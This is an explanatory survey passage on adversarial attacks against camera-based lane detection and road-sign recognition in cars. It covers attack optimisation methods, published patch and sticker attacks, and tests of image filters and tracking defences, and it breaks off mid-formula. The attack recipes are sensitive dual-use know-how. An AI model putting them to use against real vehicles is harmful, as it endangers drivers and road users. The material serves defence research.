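# Lane detection and road-sign recognition under adversarial attack: defences that do not depend on the attacked model

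## How cars read lanes and signs, and why these systems can be fooled

Many modern cars have a forward-facing camera and neural networks that interpret its images. A neural network is a program that learns a task from labelled examples by adjusting many numbers, called its weights. One network, the lane detector, finds the positions of the lane lines in a camera image. The sign recogniser, which may be a single network or a detector followed by a classifier, finds traffic signs and identifies them. The car's software uses these outputs to keep the car centred in its lane, show the driver the speed limit and, in more automated cars, slow down or stop.

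An attacker who deliberately and carefully alters the scene or the image can make a network detect a curved lane on a straight road or classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. The alteration may be a patch on the asphalt, a few stickers, a projected line of light, or a change in pixel values too faint for a person to see. One remedy is to retrain the network on attacked images, but a carmaker that buys its perception software as a sealed product cannot do that. This limitation has led to interest in defences that leave the attacked network unchanged.

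### From camera frame to steering wheel

Most attacks on lane detectors target automated lane centring, a feature that steers the car while the driver supervises. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) divides the typical system into three modules: lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation.

The lane detector marks the lane lines it finds in each camera frame. For most detectors, a fitting step then turns the marks into smooth curves, usually cubic splines or other polynomials. The controller takes the midline between the left and right curves as its path and calculates a steering angle. It may correct in proportion to the car's deviation from that path, or it may simulate the next moments of driving and choose the best plan. The second method, called model predictive control, is used in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system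 for production cars. The steering motor then turns the wheel, and the next frame shows the road from the car's new position.

That last step matters for security because an error in one frame changes what the camera sees in the next, so an attack has to keep working as it moves the car. One bad frame has little effect, but an error that lasts a second or two can carry the car over the line. The error can take several forms, and *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) lists lanes that shift sideways, vanish or rotate.

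### The families of lane detector, and how they fared under attack

Segmentation detectors classify each pixel as lane line or not, and a later step joins the lane pixels into curves. Row-wise detectors pick one position per lane in each row of the image, which makes them fast. Anchor-based detectors start from a set of straight candidate lines and adjust each one sideways. Curve-fitting detectors output the coefficients of a polynomial directly. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth family, keypoint detectors, which find scattered points along the markings and group them into lanes.

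In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, Sato and Chen tested one detector from each of the four older families against the same three attacks. They applied leftward and rightward attacks to each of 20 highway recordings and let OpenPilot's controller steer using the detector's output.

The first attack was a "dirty road patch", a greyish pattern 5.4 m wide and 36 m long that looks like dirty asphalt. It was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The second used the same sort of patch but was a black-box attack, meaning the attacker could only feed images to the network and see its outputs. The third, also black-box, was a single line drawn on the road, and a search program chose its start, end and width. An attack succeeded if the car drifted more than 0.735 m towards the chosen side within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. A car that starts in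 the middle of a 3.6 m lane touches the line after drifting 0.735 m.

| Family | Detector | Patch, white-box | Patch, black-box | Drawn line | Largest drift in 1 s, without and with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | SCNN | 78% | 43% | 58% | 0.21 m, 0.48 m |
| Row-wise | UltraFast | 75% | 50% | 83% | 0.18 m, 0.58 m |
| Anchor-based | LaneATT | 78% | 53% | 90% | 0.21 m, 0.72 m |
| Curve-fitting | PolyLaneNet | 48% | 25% | 30% | 0.20 m, 0.38 m |

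(The percentages are attack success rates from the workshop paper. The drift figures come from *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric*, where the patch was 3.6 m wide.)

The curve-fitting detector, PolyLaneNet, held up best in every column, probably in part because a cubic has only four coefficients, which limits how oddly it can bend. But it may also seem stronger than it is because attacks on it are hard to find. When Sato and Chen tested PolyLaneNet on drawn lines built against LaneATT (a transfer attack), 90% of them pushed the car more than 0.735 m to either side, compared with 48% of lines built directly against PolyLaneNet.

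The drawn-line column is the most worrying because anyone with white paint can attempt the attack. Sato and Chen point out that Tesla's Model S used segmentation and OpenPilot used curve fitting, the two families that drawn lines hurt least, and they suspect this reflects careful design. The evidence for that is thin because they tested only one detector from each family, and LaneATT was the only anchor-based detector whose code they could get. The simulation was also imperfect. Even without an attack, the car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's course in 20 to 30% of runs for three of the detectors, and in 5% for PolyLaneNet.

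These results look quite different from the scores that lane detectors usually compete on. Those scores come from TuSimple, a set of highway clips released for a 2017 contest. Its test part has 2,782 clips of one second each, with the lane lines marked by hand in the last of the 20 frames. For each lane line, TuSimple accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} tp_i ,$$

where $H$ is a set of sampled image rows and $tp_i$ is 1 if the detected point in row $i$ lies within 20 pixels of the true one, and 0 otherwise. A line counts as found if its accuracy reaches 0.85. Precision is then the share of reported lines that are real, recall is the share of real lines that the detector found, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean.

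This formula does not measure how detection errors affect driving. A distant point weighs as much as a near one, and a detected line that runs parallel to the true line but 25 pixels off scores zero even though a car could follow it. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) found that LaneATT kept the highest accuracy of the four models under the drawn-line attack, at 78% on TuSimple clips. In the steering simulation, the same kind of attack succeeded against it nine times out of ten. Restoring TuSimple accuracy therefore does not necessarily restore safe steering, and lateral deviation, the distance the car drifts, is the better measure where a study reports it.

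### From camera frame to a named sign

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) divides sign recognition into two tasks. Detection draws a box around each sign in the camera image, and classification labels the contents of each box, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 45". Traditionally, the software crops each box, resizes it and passes it to a classifier. Newer detectors such as the YOLO series do both tasks in one pass.

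A car sees the same sign in many frames as it approaches, so the software can combine results from several frames before it acts. It may also keep a detected sign in memory. In three of the four car models tested in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a detected sign stayed in memory until the car had passed the sign's position. The result then goes to the dashboard display or to the software that controls speed and braking.

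Attacks on sign recognition can have three aims. A hiding attack stops the network from detecting a real sign. An appearing attack makes the network mistake something else for a sign. In a misclassification attack, the network detects the sign but identifies it as the wrong type.

Most of the experiments use one or both of two datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 images of single signs in 43 classes, with some images as small as 15 by 15 pixels. LISA, an American dataset, has about 6,000 annotated images of whole road scenes, with signs in 47 classes. GTSRB tests only the classifier, so a defence's good results on it do not show whether the car would have found the sign.

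Pavlitska and colleagues argue that sign recognition is unusually vulnerable to attack because only the camera can do it, so lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, cannot make up for the camera's errors. That seems right for the sensors on the car, but it leaves out stored maps, which can hold speed limits and the positions of stop signs.

### How an attacker computes the change

An image can be written as a list of pixel values $x$, with the correct answer written as $y$. The loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to make the loss large.

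The attacker needs some limit, or the problem is trivial (one could just paint over the sign). A bounded perturbation may change every pixel, each by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

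The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, brightening the pixel by $\varepsilon$ if the rate is positive and darkening it by $\varepsilon$ if it is negative. The attack requires computing the gradient only once. On a small classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps instead of one large one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard,

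$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is a projection that, after each step, moves any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, so PGD can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM treats it as flat. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching almost the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. The conjecture is well supported, though unproven, and it explains why FGSM alone is a weak test of a defence.

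An adversarial patch obeys a different limit. The attacker may touch only one region, but may set its pixels to any value:

$$x_{adv} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot p,$$

where $M$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $p$ is the patch. Patches suit the road, because an attacker can print one and stick it down. A bounded perturbation covers the sky and the trees as well, so in practice it needs access to the camera's data.

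Neither method strictly requires white-box access. An attacker who can query the network can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and recording the outputs. Sato and Chen built their black-box road patch this way.

### Making an attack survive angle and light

Early attacks were fragile. A pattern computed for one exact image often failed once the camera moved or the light changed, and for a while this looked like a reason not to worry about cars. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, removed it with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker writes down a distribution $T$ of things that might happen between the object and the network (rotation, scaling, a change of brightness, camera noise) and optimises the average result over all of them:

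$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the network's confidence in the attacker's chosen label $y^{*}$ after the transformation $t$. The second penalises visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. At each step, the program draws a new batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average gradient.

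Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture made this way and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. A similar baseball became an espresso in 59. The robustness has a price, in that a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger and more visible change. (The same trick is available against defences: an attacker who knows that a car blurs its images can put the blur into $T$.)

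Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, brought the idea to road signs with an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^{*}\big).$$

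The mask $M_x$ confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, and the first term keeps it small. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the loss with respect to the target label $y^{*}$, averaged over a collection $X^V$ of sign images, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to match each image. Unlike the turtle's designers, Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs from different distances and angles as well as synthetic variations, because they held that synthetic ones miss some physical effects. To place the stickers, they first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, then limited the mask to graffiti-like shapes where the changes were concentrated.

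Researchers tested black and white stickers on a real stop sign against two classifiers they had trained. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on the 17 most common LISA signs, had 91% clean accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the German data with its stop signs replaced by American ones, had 95.7%. The stickers made LISA-CNN classify the sign as "speed limit 45" in all photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of frames sampled from video taken from a car approaching at no more than 20 mph. They made GTSRB-CNN classify it as "speed limit 80" in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of sampled video frames.

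These numbers became the field's reference point, but they are easy to overinterpret. The experimenters cropped each sign by hand, so the tests did not include a detector. With a random crop, the rate at which the attack produced its chosen label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the false label a confidence of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30.

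Newer classifiers can still be fooled. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes RP2 patches printed as two bars that cover about 19% of a "speed limit 35" sign. Without a defence, four widely used networks, two ResNets and two transformers, each classified four photographs of the sign and together got 6 of the 16 right. The sample is tiny, but all four networks are far deeper than LISA-CNN, which has three convolutional layers.

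### Why tiny changes add up

It still seems strange that a change of 1% in brightness could turn one answer into another. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only multiplication. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$, multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding everything up, and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. If there are $n$ pixels, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score, then the score falls by

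$$\varepsilon \cdot m \cdot n .$$

If a grey image is 100 by 100 pixels, it has $n = 10{,}000$ brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.05 (some positive, some negative) and the clean image of a stop sign scores +3. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. That change is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5, from +3 to −2, so the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

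Random noise of the same strength has little effect. If each pixel independently moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel and the typical change in the score is 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundred times smaller than the attack's. The attack works because every pixel pushes the score in the same direction. The gap widens in larger images. At 200 by 200 pixels, with weights of the same size, the attack changes the score by 20 and the noise typically changes it by 0.1.

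The same calculation applies to patches. A 20 by 20 patch covers 400 pixels, or 4% of the image. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5, from mid-grey to black or white, the score changes by 0.5 × 0.05 × 400 = 10.

Real networks are not linear, and how far the argument applies to them is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by tracing how a network's output changes along the line from a clean image to its FGSM version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the output bent more in the FGSM direction than in a random one. So the strict version of the explanation is false. The weaker version, that many small coordinated changes add up while random ones cancel, does not need exact linearity and still seems the best intuition available.

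Tests on driving software only partly support the expectation that stronger attacks do more harm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the part of the picture that shows the car ahead and measured the error in OpenPilot's distance estimate at ranges under 20 m. As expected, the average error was smallest for random noise (0.30 m), larger for FGSM (18.34 m) and largest for an automatic version of PGD (34.45 m). On stop signs, however, random noise harmed a YOLOv8 detector about as much as FGSM did, and the PGD variant barely harmed it, most likely because the attack was a poor fit for that detector. A defence tested against an attack that was already failing will appear very effective.

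### What roads add to the problem

A lane line is just a pale stripe on a dark surface, and sealed cracks, tyre marks and sunlight between the bars of a railing can look similar. A detector that relies on local texture has little information to tell them apart. Sato and Chen guess that this is why drawn lines fooled UltraFast much more often than SCNN, which may make more use of the wider scene, such as the fact that lane lines run roughly parallel.

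Tests without an attacker provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator to add shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic to clean scenes, then ran seven lane detectors on them. TuSimple-style accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points on average and by 7.20 points for shadows. The keypoint detector GANet lost the most, dropping from 88.1% to 80.6%. SCNN lost the least but started with the lowest accuracy. If accidental effects reduce accuracy this much, deliberate false lines should be expected to reduce it more. Accidental effects also make defence harder, because a defence must reject false lines while still accepting real ones that are faded, cracked or shadowed.

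People rely on the lettering of a road sign, whereas recognisers rely more on shape and colour, as *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found for stop signs. The balance surely varies between networks. In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023), a green octagon with the word STOP was still classified as a stop sign with over 80% confidence, so shape counted for more than colour there. Because signs stand unguarded at the roadside, an attacker can alter the features a network uses while leaving intact those a passer-by would check.

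### Where a defence can stand

The best-known defence, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly. This changes the network's weights, so the defender must own the network and be willing to retrain it. The protection is also only partial. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

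A model-agnostic defence treats the protected network as a black box. It may feed the network images and read its answers (some defences also need the confidence scores), but it does not use or change the weights. In principle, the same defence can therefore protect a bought-in lane detector and, later, its replacement. It may not help every network equally, though, and only tests on several networks can show whether it does. In 2022, Sato and Chen knew of no production driving system with any defence against adversarial attacks.

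There are four places to put one.

A defence placed before the network alters the image. An input filter applies a fixed operation, such as JPEG compression or median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Purification rebuilds the image with a generative model, a network trained on ordinary pictures, in the hope of removing the attack. Every camera image passes through this stage, so it can also remove detail when there is no attack.

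The defence operates outside the network, running it several times on copies of the image with different parts covered and comparing the answers. If one of the covers hides the whole patch, the patch cannot affect at least one of the answers. This takes more computing time, since ten copies require ten runs.

A defence placed after the network checks its output, for instance by testing whether a reported lane matches real markings in the image. It can raise an alarm or discard a wrong answer, but it usually cannot supply the right one, so the car needs a sensible fallback for when a lane is discarded.

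A defence that runs beside the network compares the network's output with evidence that the attacker has not touched, such as a stored map, another sensor or the movement of other traffic. Sato and Chen mention high-definition maps as an example, but note that they are expensive because the car must know its own position very accurately and somebody must keep the map up to date.

### How to measure success and cost

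Clean accuracy is how often the defended system is right when nobody is attacking it. Comparing this with the accuracy of the same system without the defence shows how much accuracy drivers lose to the defence in everyday use. Accuracy under attack is how often the defended system is right on attacked images.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal, and the goal makes a large difference. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In the random-crop test of the RP2 stickers on GTSRB-CNN, the targeted rate was 60% and the untargeted rate 100%. Eykholt and colleagues also count only those positions from which the network recognised the clean sign correctly:

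$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked image gets the target label and clean image was right}}{\text{clean image was right}} .$$

This keeps the network's ordinary mistakes from inflating the attack success rate, but not every study does it. For lane centring, the attacker normally aims to make the car deviate laterally beyond some limit, such as the 0.735 m above.

Precision and recall mean the same for sign detectors as for lane detectors, except that sign detectors report boxes instead of lines. Many studies combine the two measures into mAP50, a form of mean average precision. A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half of the total area the two cover. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class of sign, and mAP50 is the mean across classes.

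Defences that raise alarms also need to be judged on their false-alarm rate, the share of genuine inputs flagged as attacks, and their miss rate, the share of attacks passed as genuine. Most such defences have a threshold that can be adjusted to lower one rate at the expense of raising the other, so either rate alone is close to meaningless. False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because nearly all driving happens with no attacker present. A system that checks 20 frames a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame will raise about 12 false alarms a minute.

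All these rates describe only the attacks tested. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of both the defence and the network, may do much better. Certified accuracy is the only measure that does not depend on the attacker's skill. It is the share of test images for which the network's answer is correct and a mathematical proof shows that no attack of a stated kind can change it. The guarantee is limited to that kind of attack, so a proof for one patch covering up to 2% of the image does not apply to a patch covering 3%, or to two patches.

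## Simple image filters against a printed road patch

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) showed that stickers on the road could lead a self-steering Tesla into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

Jing, Tang and colleagues describe in *Too Good to Be Safe* how they designed the stickers. They reverse-engineered the software of a Model S so that they could swap the camera image in its memory and read out the lanes it detected. A search program then drew thousands of possible markings on the image to find one that was hard to see but produced a strong false lane. Long, narrow markings worked best. On a real road, a single white sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long created a false lane line. At a crossroads, where the painted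 lines stop, the car followed a false line at over 40 km/h and ended up 5.1 m off course, facing oncoming traffic.

Jing and colleagues blamed over-sensitivity, because the detector accepted a strip far thinner than any real lane line. The setting probably mattered too. The car swerved where there were no real lane lines to conflict with the false one, although CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* described stickers placed over road markings. Lane centring is meant for roads with lane lines, and those roads are harder to attack.

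### A patch for roads with lane lines

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the lane detector in OpenPilot v0.7.0, from December 2019, with the dirty road patch that Sato and Chen later used on other detectors. The 2020 study compared the patch with the best straight white line that would fit in the same area. In an area 12 m long, the line pushed the car out of its lane in 2.5% of cases and the patch in 66%. At 36 m, the figures were 54% for the line and 100% for the patch.

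A single wrong frame barely moves the car. OpenPilot's lane detector processes 20 frames a second, and the steering angle can change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Between frames, it can therefore change by at most 5 × 0.25° = 1.25°, even if the controller commands 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. The car has to move 735 mm to touch the lane line on a highway.

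But the errors compound if the detector errs in the same direction in every frame. The steering angle then grows in proportion to time, the car's heading with the square of time, and its sideways drift with the cube. As a rough estimate, 14 wrong frames in a row could move the car 14³ × 0.3 mm, or about 0.8 m, in 0.7 seconds.

The attacker therefore has to account for how the patch itself changes the car's view from frame to frame. Expectation over transformation does not account for this because it draws viewpoints at random. When Sato and colleagues used it to design patches from single frames, only half of the 36 m patches worked, and none of the 12 m ones did.

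Their solution was to simulate the car's motion while designing the patch. They started from one ordinary recording of the target road and repeated four steps for each frame:

1. Convert the recorded frame to a view from above and paste the patch onto the road.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match the attacked car's position, then convert it back to the camera's view.
3. Run OpenPilot on the new frame to get a steering angle.
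4. Put the angle and speed into a motion model to find where the car will be in the next frame.

The motion model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel, and calculates its path from the speed, the steering angle and the distance between the axles. After each simulated drive, the program calculates how every pixel of the patch should change, averages the changes over all frames and adjusts the patch. The average gives more weight to frames in which the patch takes up more of the picture.

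To work out those changes, the program needs a goal with a gradient. The steering angle would be the natural choice, but gradients generally cannot pass through the controller's calculations. Sato and colleagues used the path that the controller tries to follow instead. Their "lane-bending" objective adds up the slope of this path at many points:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d \in D_t} \nabla \rho_t(d).$$

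Here $\rho_t(d)$ is the sideways position of the path at distance $d$ ahead of the car in frame $t$, $\nabla \rho_t(d)$ is its slope, and $D_t$ is the set of points along the path. The attacker increases the sum to bend the path one way and decreases it to bend the path the other way, and the controller then steers along the bent path. A penalty keeps the dirt-like stains on the patch faint. The stains must also be grey and darker than the lane lines, and the patch reproduces any real line that it covers, so a person still sees the correct lane.

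The main test used 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. Each clip was tested with one attack steering the car left and one steering it right, for 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane line within the driver's 2.5-second reaction time. On the narrower local roads, the car had to drift only 0.285 m to reach the line. With the faintest stains, 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking 0.903 seconds on average. At each of two stronger settings, all 80 attacks succeeded and took slightly less time.

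Sato and colleagues added these patches to the recordings digitally. They also printed one for a 1:12 model road, where OpenPilot's camera unit output a left steering angle of 24.5°, close to the intended 23.4°. They never drove a real car over a full-size patch. In their test with a Toyota Camry, they instead fed false lane positions directly into the steering software, and the car hit cardboard obstacles in all ten runs.

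### What the five filters do to an image

Sato and colleagues then tried five model-agnostic defences that process the image before it reaches the lane detector.

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and uses a discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a mixture of smooth and finely rippled patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ripples, and people barely notice the loss. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022) explains that an attacker who wants to stay invisible also aims for changes people barely notice, so compression may remove the attack. The tests used quality settings from 50 down to 1, where lower numbers mean heavier compression.

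Bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer levels. An ordinary image stores each colour channel as one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits. With 3 bits, only 8 values remain: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. The table applies this rounding to invented pixels.

| Pixel | Before | After reduction to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 110 | 109 |
| The same road pixel with a faint attack (+3) | 113 | 109 |
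| Slightly lighter road | 126 | 109 |
| The same lighter pixel with a faint attack (+3) | 129 | 146 |
| Stain on a road patch (+50) | 160 | 146 |
| Lane line | 215 | 219 |

The filter removes the faint attack from the darker road pixel. The lighter pixel lies close to a rounding boundary, so the filter turns a change of 3 into a change of 37. The stain still stands out clearly from the road. Sato and colleagues tested every bit depth from 7 down to 2.

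Median blur is good at removing isolated specks. Suppose a 3 by 3 block of road contains one bright pixel:

$$\begin{matrix}108 & 110 & 112\\ 109 & 160 & 111\\ 107 & 113 & 110\end{matrix}$$

In order, the values are 107, 108, 109, 110, 110, 111, 112, 113 and 160. The median is 110, so the speck disappears. If a stain with values of about 160 covers five of the nine pixels, the median is also about 160 and the stain remains. The filter is dangerous for lane detection for the same reason. In a 5 by 5 block, the smallest size tested, a distant lane line two pixels wide fills only 10 of the 25 pixels, so the filter erases it.

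Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every pixel, which may disrupt the coordinated pixel changes that a faint attack relies on. The strongest noise tested had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or about 13 of the 256 brightness levels.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the image from it. If trained only on ordinary driving scenes, it should rebuild ordinary roads but not an attacker's pattern. Sato and colleagues trained four designs on driving images, leaving out the 80 test scenarios. Some designs used much shorter codes than others. Shorter codes should remove more of the attack but also more of the road.

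### Why the filters failed

The test repeated the 80 attacks with each filter at several strengths. It also measured how often the car stayed in its lane when there was no attack. Every filter reduced the attack success rate at high enough strength, but the car then also began to leave its lane on clean roads. At settings where the car always stayed in its lane on clean roads, 99 to 100% of attacks still worked.

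This result is bad even though staying in the lane is a lenient standard for normal driving, since a car could weave noticeably and still meet it. Sato and colleagues also do not describe redesigning the patches to defeat each filter, as an adaptive attacker would.

They suggest that the filters failed because they were designed for faint digital noise, while the stains on a road patch are visible. The sizes of the changes fit this explanation. The strongest stains were brighter than the road by about 20% of the full brightness range, or 51 levels, whereas faint attacks often change a pixel by only a few levels.

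But the way they made the patch could also explain the result. They blurred both the patch and the gradients during design so that the patch would still work with a slightly out-of-focus camera. A pattern that relied on fine detail would have failed at that stage, so the finished patch was already prepared for some kinds of filtering. They did not test a patch designed without blurring, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

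If a filter's success depended only on how visible the attack was, filters should stop faint attacks and fail against visible ones. Later experiments on other driving tasks give only mixed support for the prediction about faint attacks. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) tested four of the filters against nearly invisible patches that disrupt OpenPilot's detection of the car ahead. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction lowered the attack success rate at some settings, but noise and median blur made the software worse at detecting the car.

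Chen and colleagues found weaker protection in their tests of OpenPilot's distance estimates. At ranges under 20 m, median blur reduced the average error under FGSM only from 18.3 m to 17.6 m, and bit-depth reduction raised it to 19.5 m. Random resizing and padding cut the error to 4.6 m at that range. But at 60 to 80 m, it produced errors of more than 20 m, even on images with only mild random noise, where the undefended error was 0.14 m. Median blur did better on stop signs, where it raised mAP50 under FGSM from 73% to 85%.

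Filtering can also stop visible patches. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch attack on networks that control robot arms from camera images. JPEG compression at a quality of about 50 to 60 or lower cut the attack's success rate to between 0 and 12% in three of four sets of simulated tasks. When the attacker accounted for compression while designing the patch, the success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%.

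*APARATE* (2023) reports a patch that withstood filtering better. The patch attacks a network that estimates distances from a single driving image, and it still caused an average error of more than 5 m after filtering. Median blur also badly reduced the network's accuracy on clean images.

Whether a filter works seems to depend less on how visible the attack is than on whether the attack relies on finer detail than the network normally needs. Filtering is poorly suited to lane detection because distant lane lines are thin and faint, so a filter strong enough to remove broad stains will probably damage those lines first.

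### Later tests with stripes of sunlight

OpenPilot's lane detector has changed many times since the 2019 version. The best later test of these filters on lane detection is in the 2026 update of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024). In this attack, sunlight passes through two long slots in a roadside canopy and casts two bright stripes inside the canopy's shadow. Stripes 6 to 36 cm wide and more than 10 m long fooled all three detectors tested: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet.

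The researchers applied each filter to the images in which the attack had worked and checked whether the false line disappeared. JPEG compression removed the most false lines, 39 to 45%, but only at quality 1, which visibly ruins the image. At quality 30 or above, which is more realistic for driving, it generally removed fewer than 25%. Bit-depth reduction removed at most about 18%, and Gaussian noise and median blur removed almost none.

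All such filters assume that attacks look statistically different from natural images, according to *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), a study of attacks on detected road boundaries. These stripes of sunlight break that assumption because they are natural image features. They also have the shape and brightness of lane lines, so a filter has no obvious way to remove them and keep the real lines.

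The same attack worked on OpenPilot v0.9.5, a much newer version than the one Sato and colleagues tested. On a mock road with a lane 1.6 m wide, a Honda Civic running v0.9.5 followed the stripes into cardboard barriers. This does not show that the original road patch would still work on newer versions. The filter tests used only the three research detectors, so they do not show how well filters would protect a current OpenPilot.

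### Reducing the damage after detection

Since filtering the image did so little, Sato and colleagues suggested comparing the detected lanes with a detailed map or with lidar. A cheaper option is to compare them with the lanes the car detected in recent frames. Lane lines rarely jump sideways between frames, so a sudden change is suspicious.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* also tested this idea with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter uses earlier frames to predict where each lane line should be, then combines the prediction with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Tracking stopped the system from accepting the false line in 58.5 to 68% of cases, more than any image filter did. It needs only the detector's output, so it can be used with any lane detector. A dirty road patch might be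 harder to catch this way, because it can bend the detected lane gradually over many frames.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, tested a more elaborate approach against the road patch itself. They had noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in its lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a patch. The original software responds to low confidence by relying less on the lane lines and more on a path that the network predicts directly. The patch bends that path too, so this fallback steers the car the wrong way.

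Their system switches to a cautious mode when confidence falls below a threshold. It first estimates how uncertain the network is about each point on a lane line:

$$\sigma_{total}^2 = \sigma_{data}^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2.$$

OpenPilot's network already outputs the first term, which estimates the uncertainty that comes from noise in the image. The second term is calculated with a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The system runs the network $T = 20$ times, randomly switching off about 20% of the units in certain layers each time, and records each predicted position $\mu_t$. The second term measures how widely these positions spread around their average $\bar{\mu}$.

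The planner moves each lane line inwards by $\sigma_{total}$, which leaves a narrower area that is more likely to be safe. It plots a cautious path through this area, relying more on whichever line is less uncertain, and blends it with OpenPilot's original path:

$$p = c \cdot p_{original} + (1-c) \cdot p_{cautious},$$

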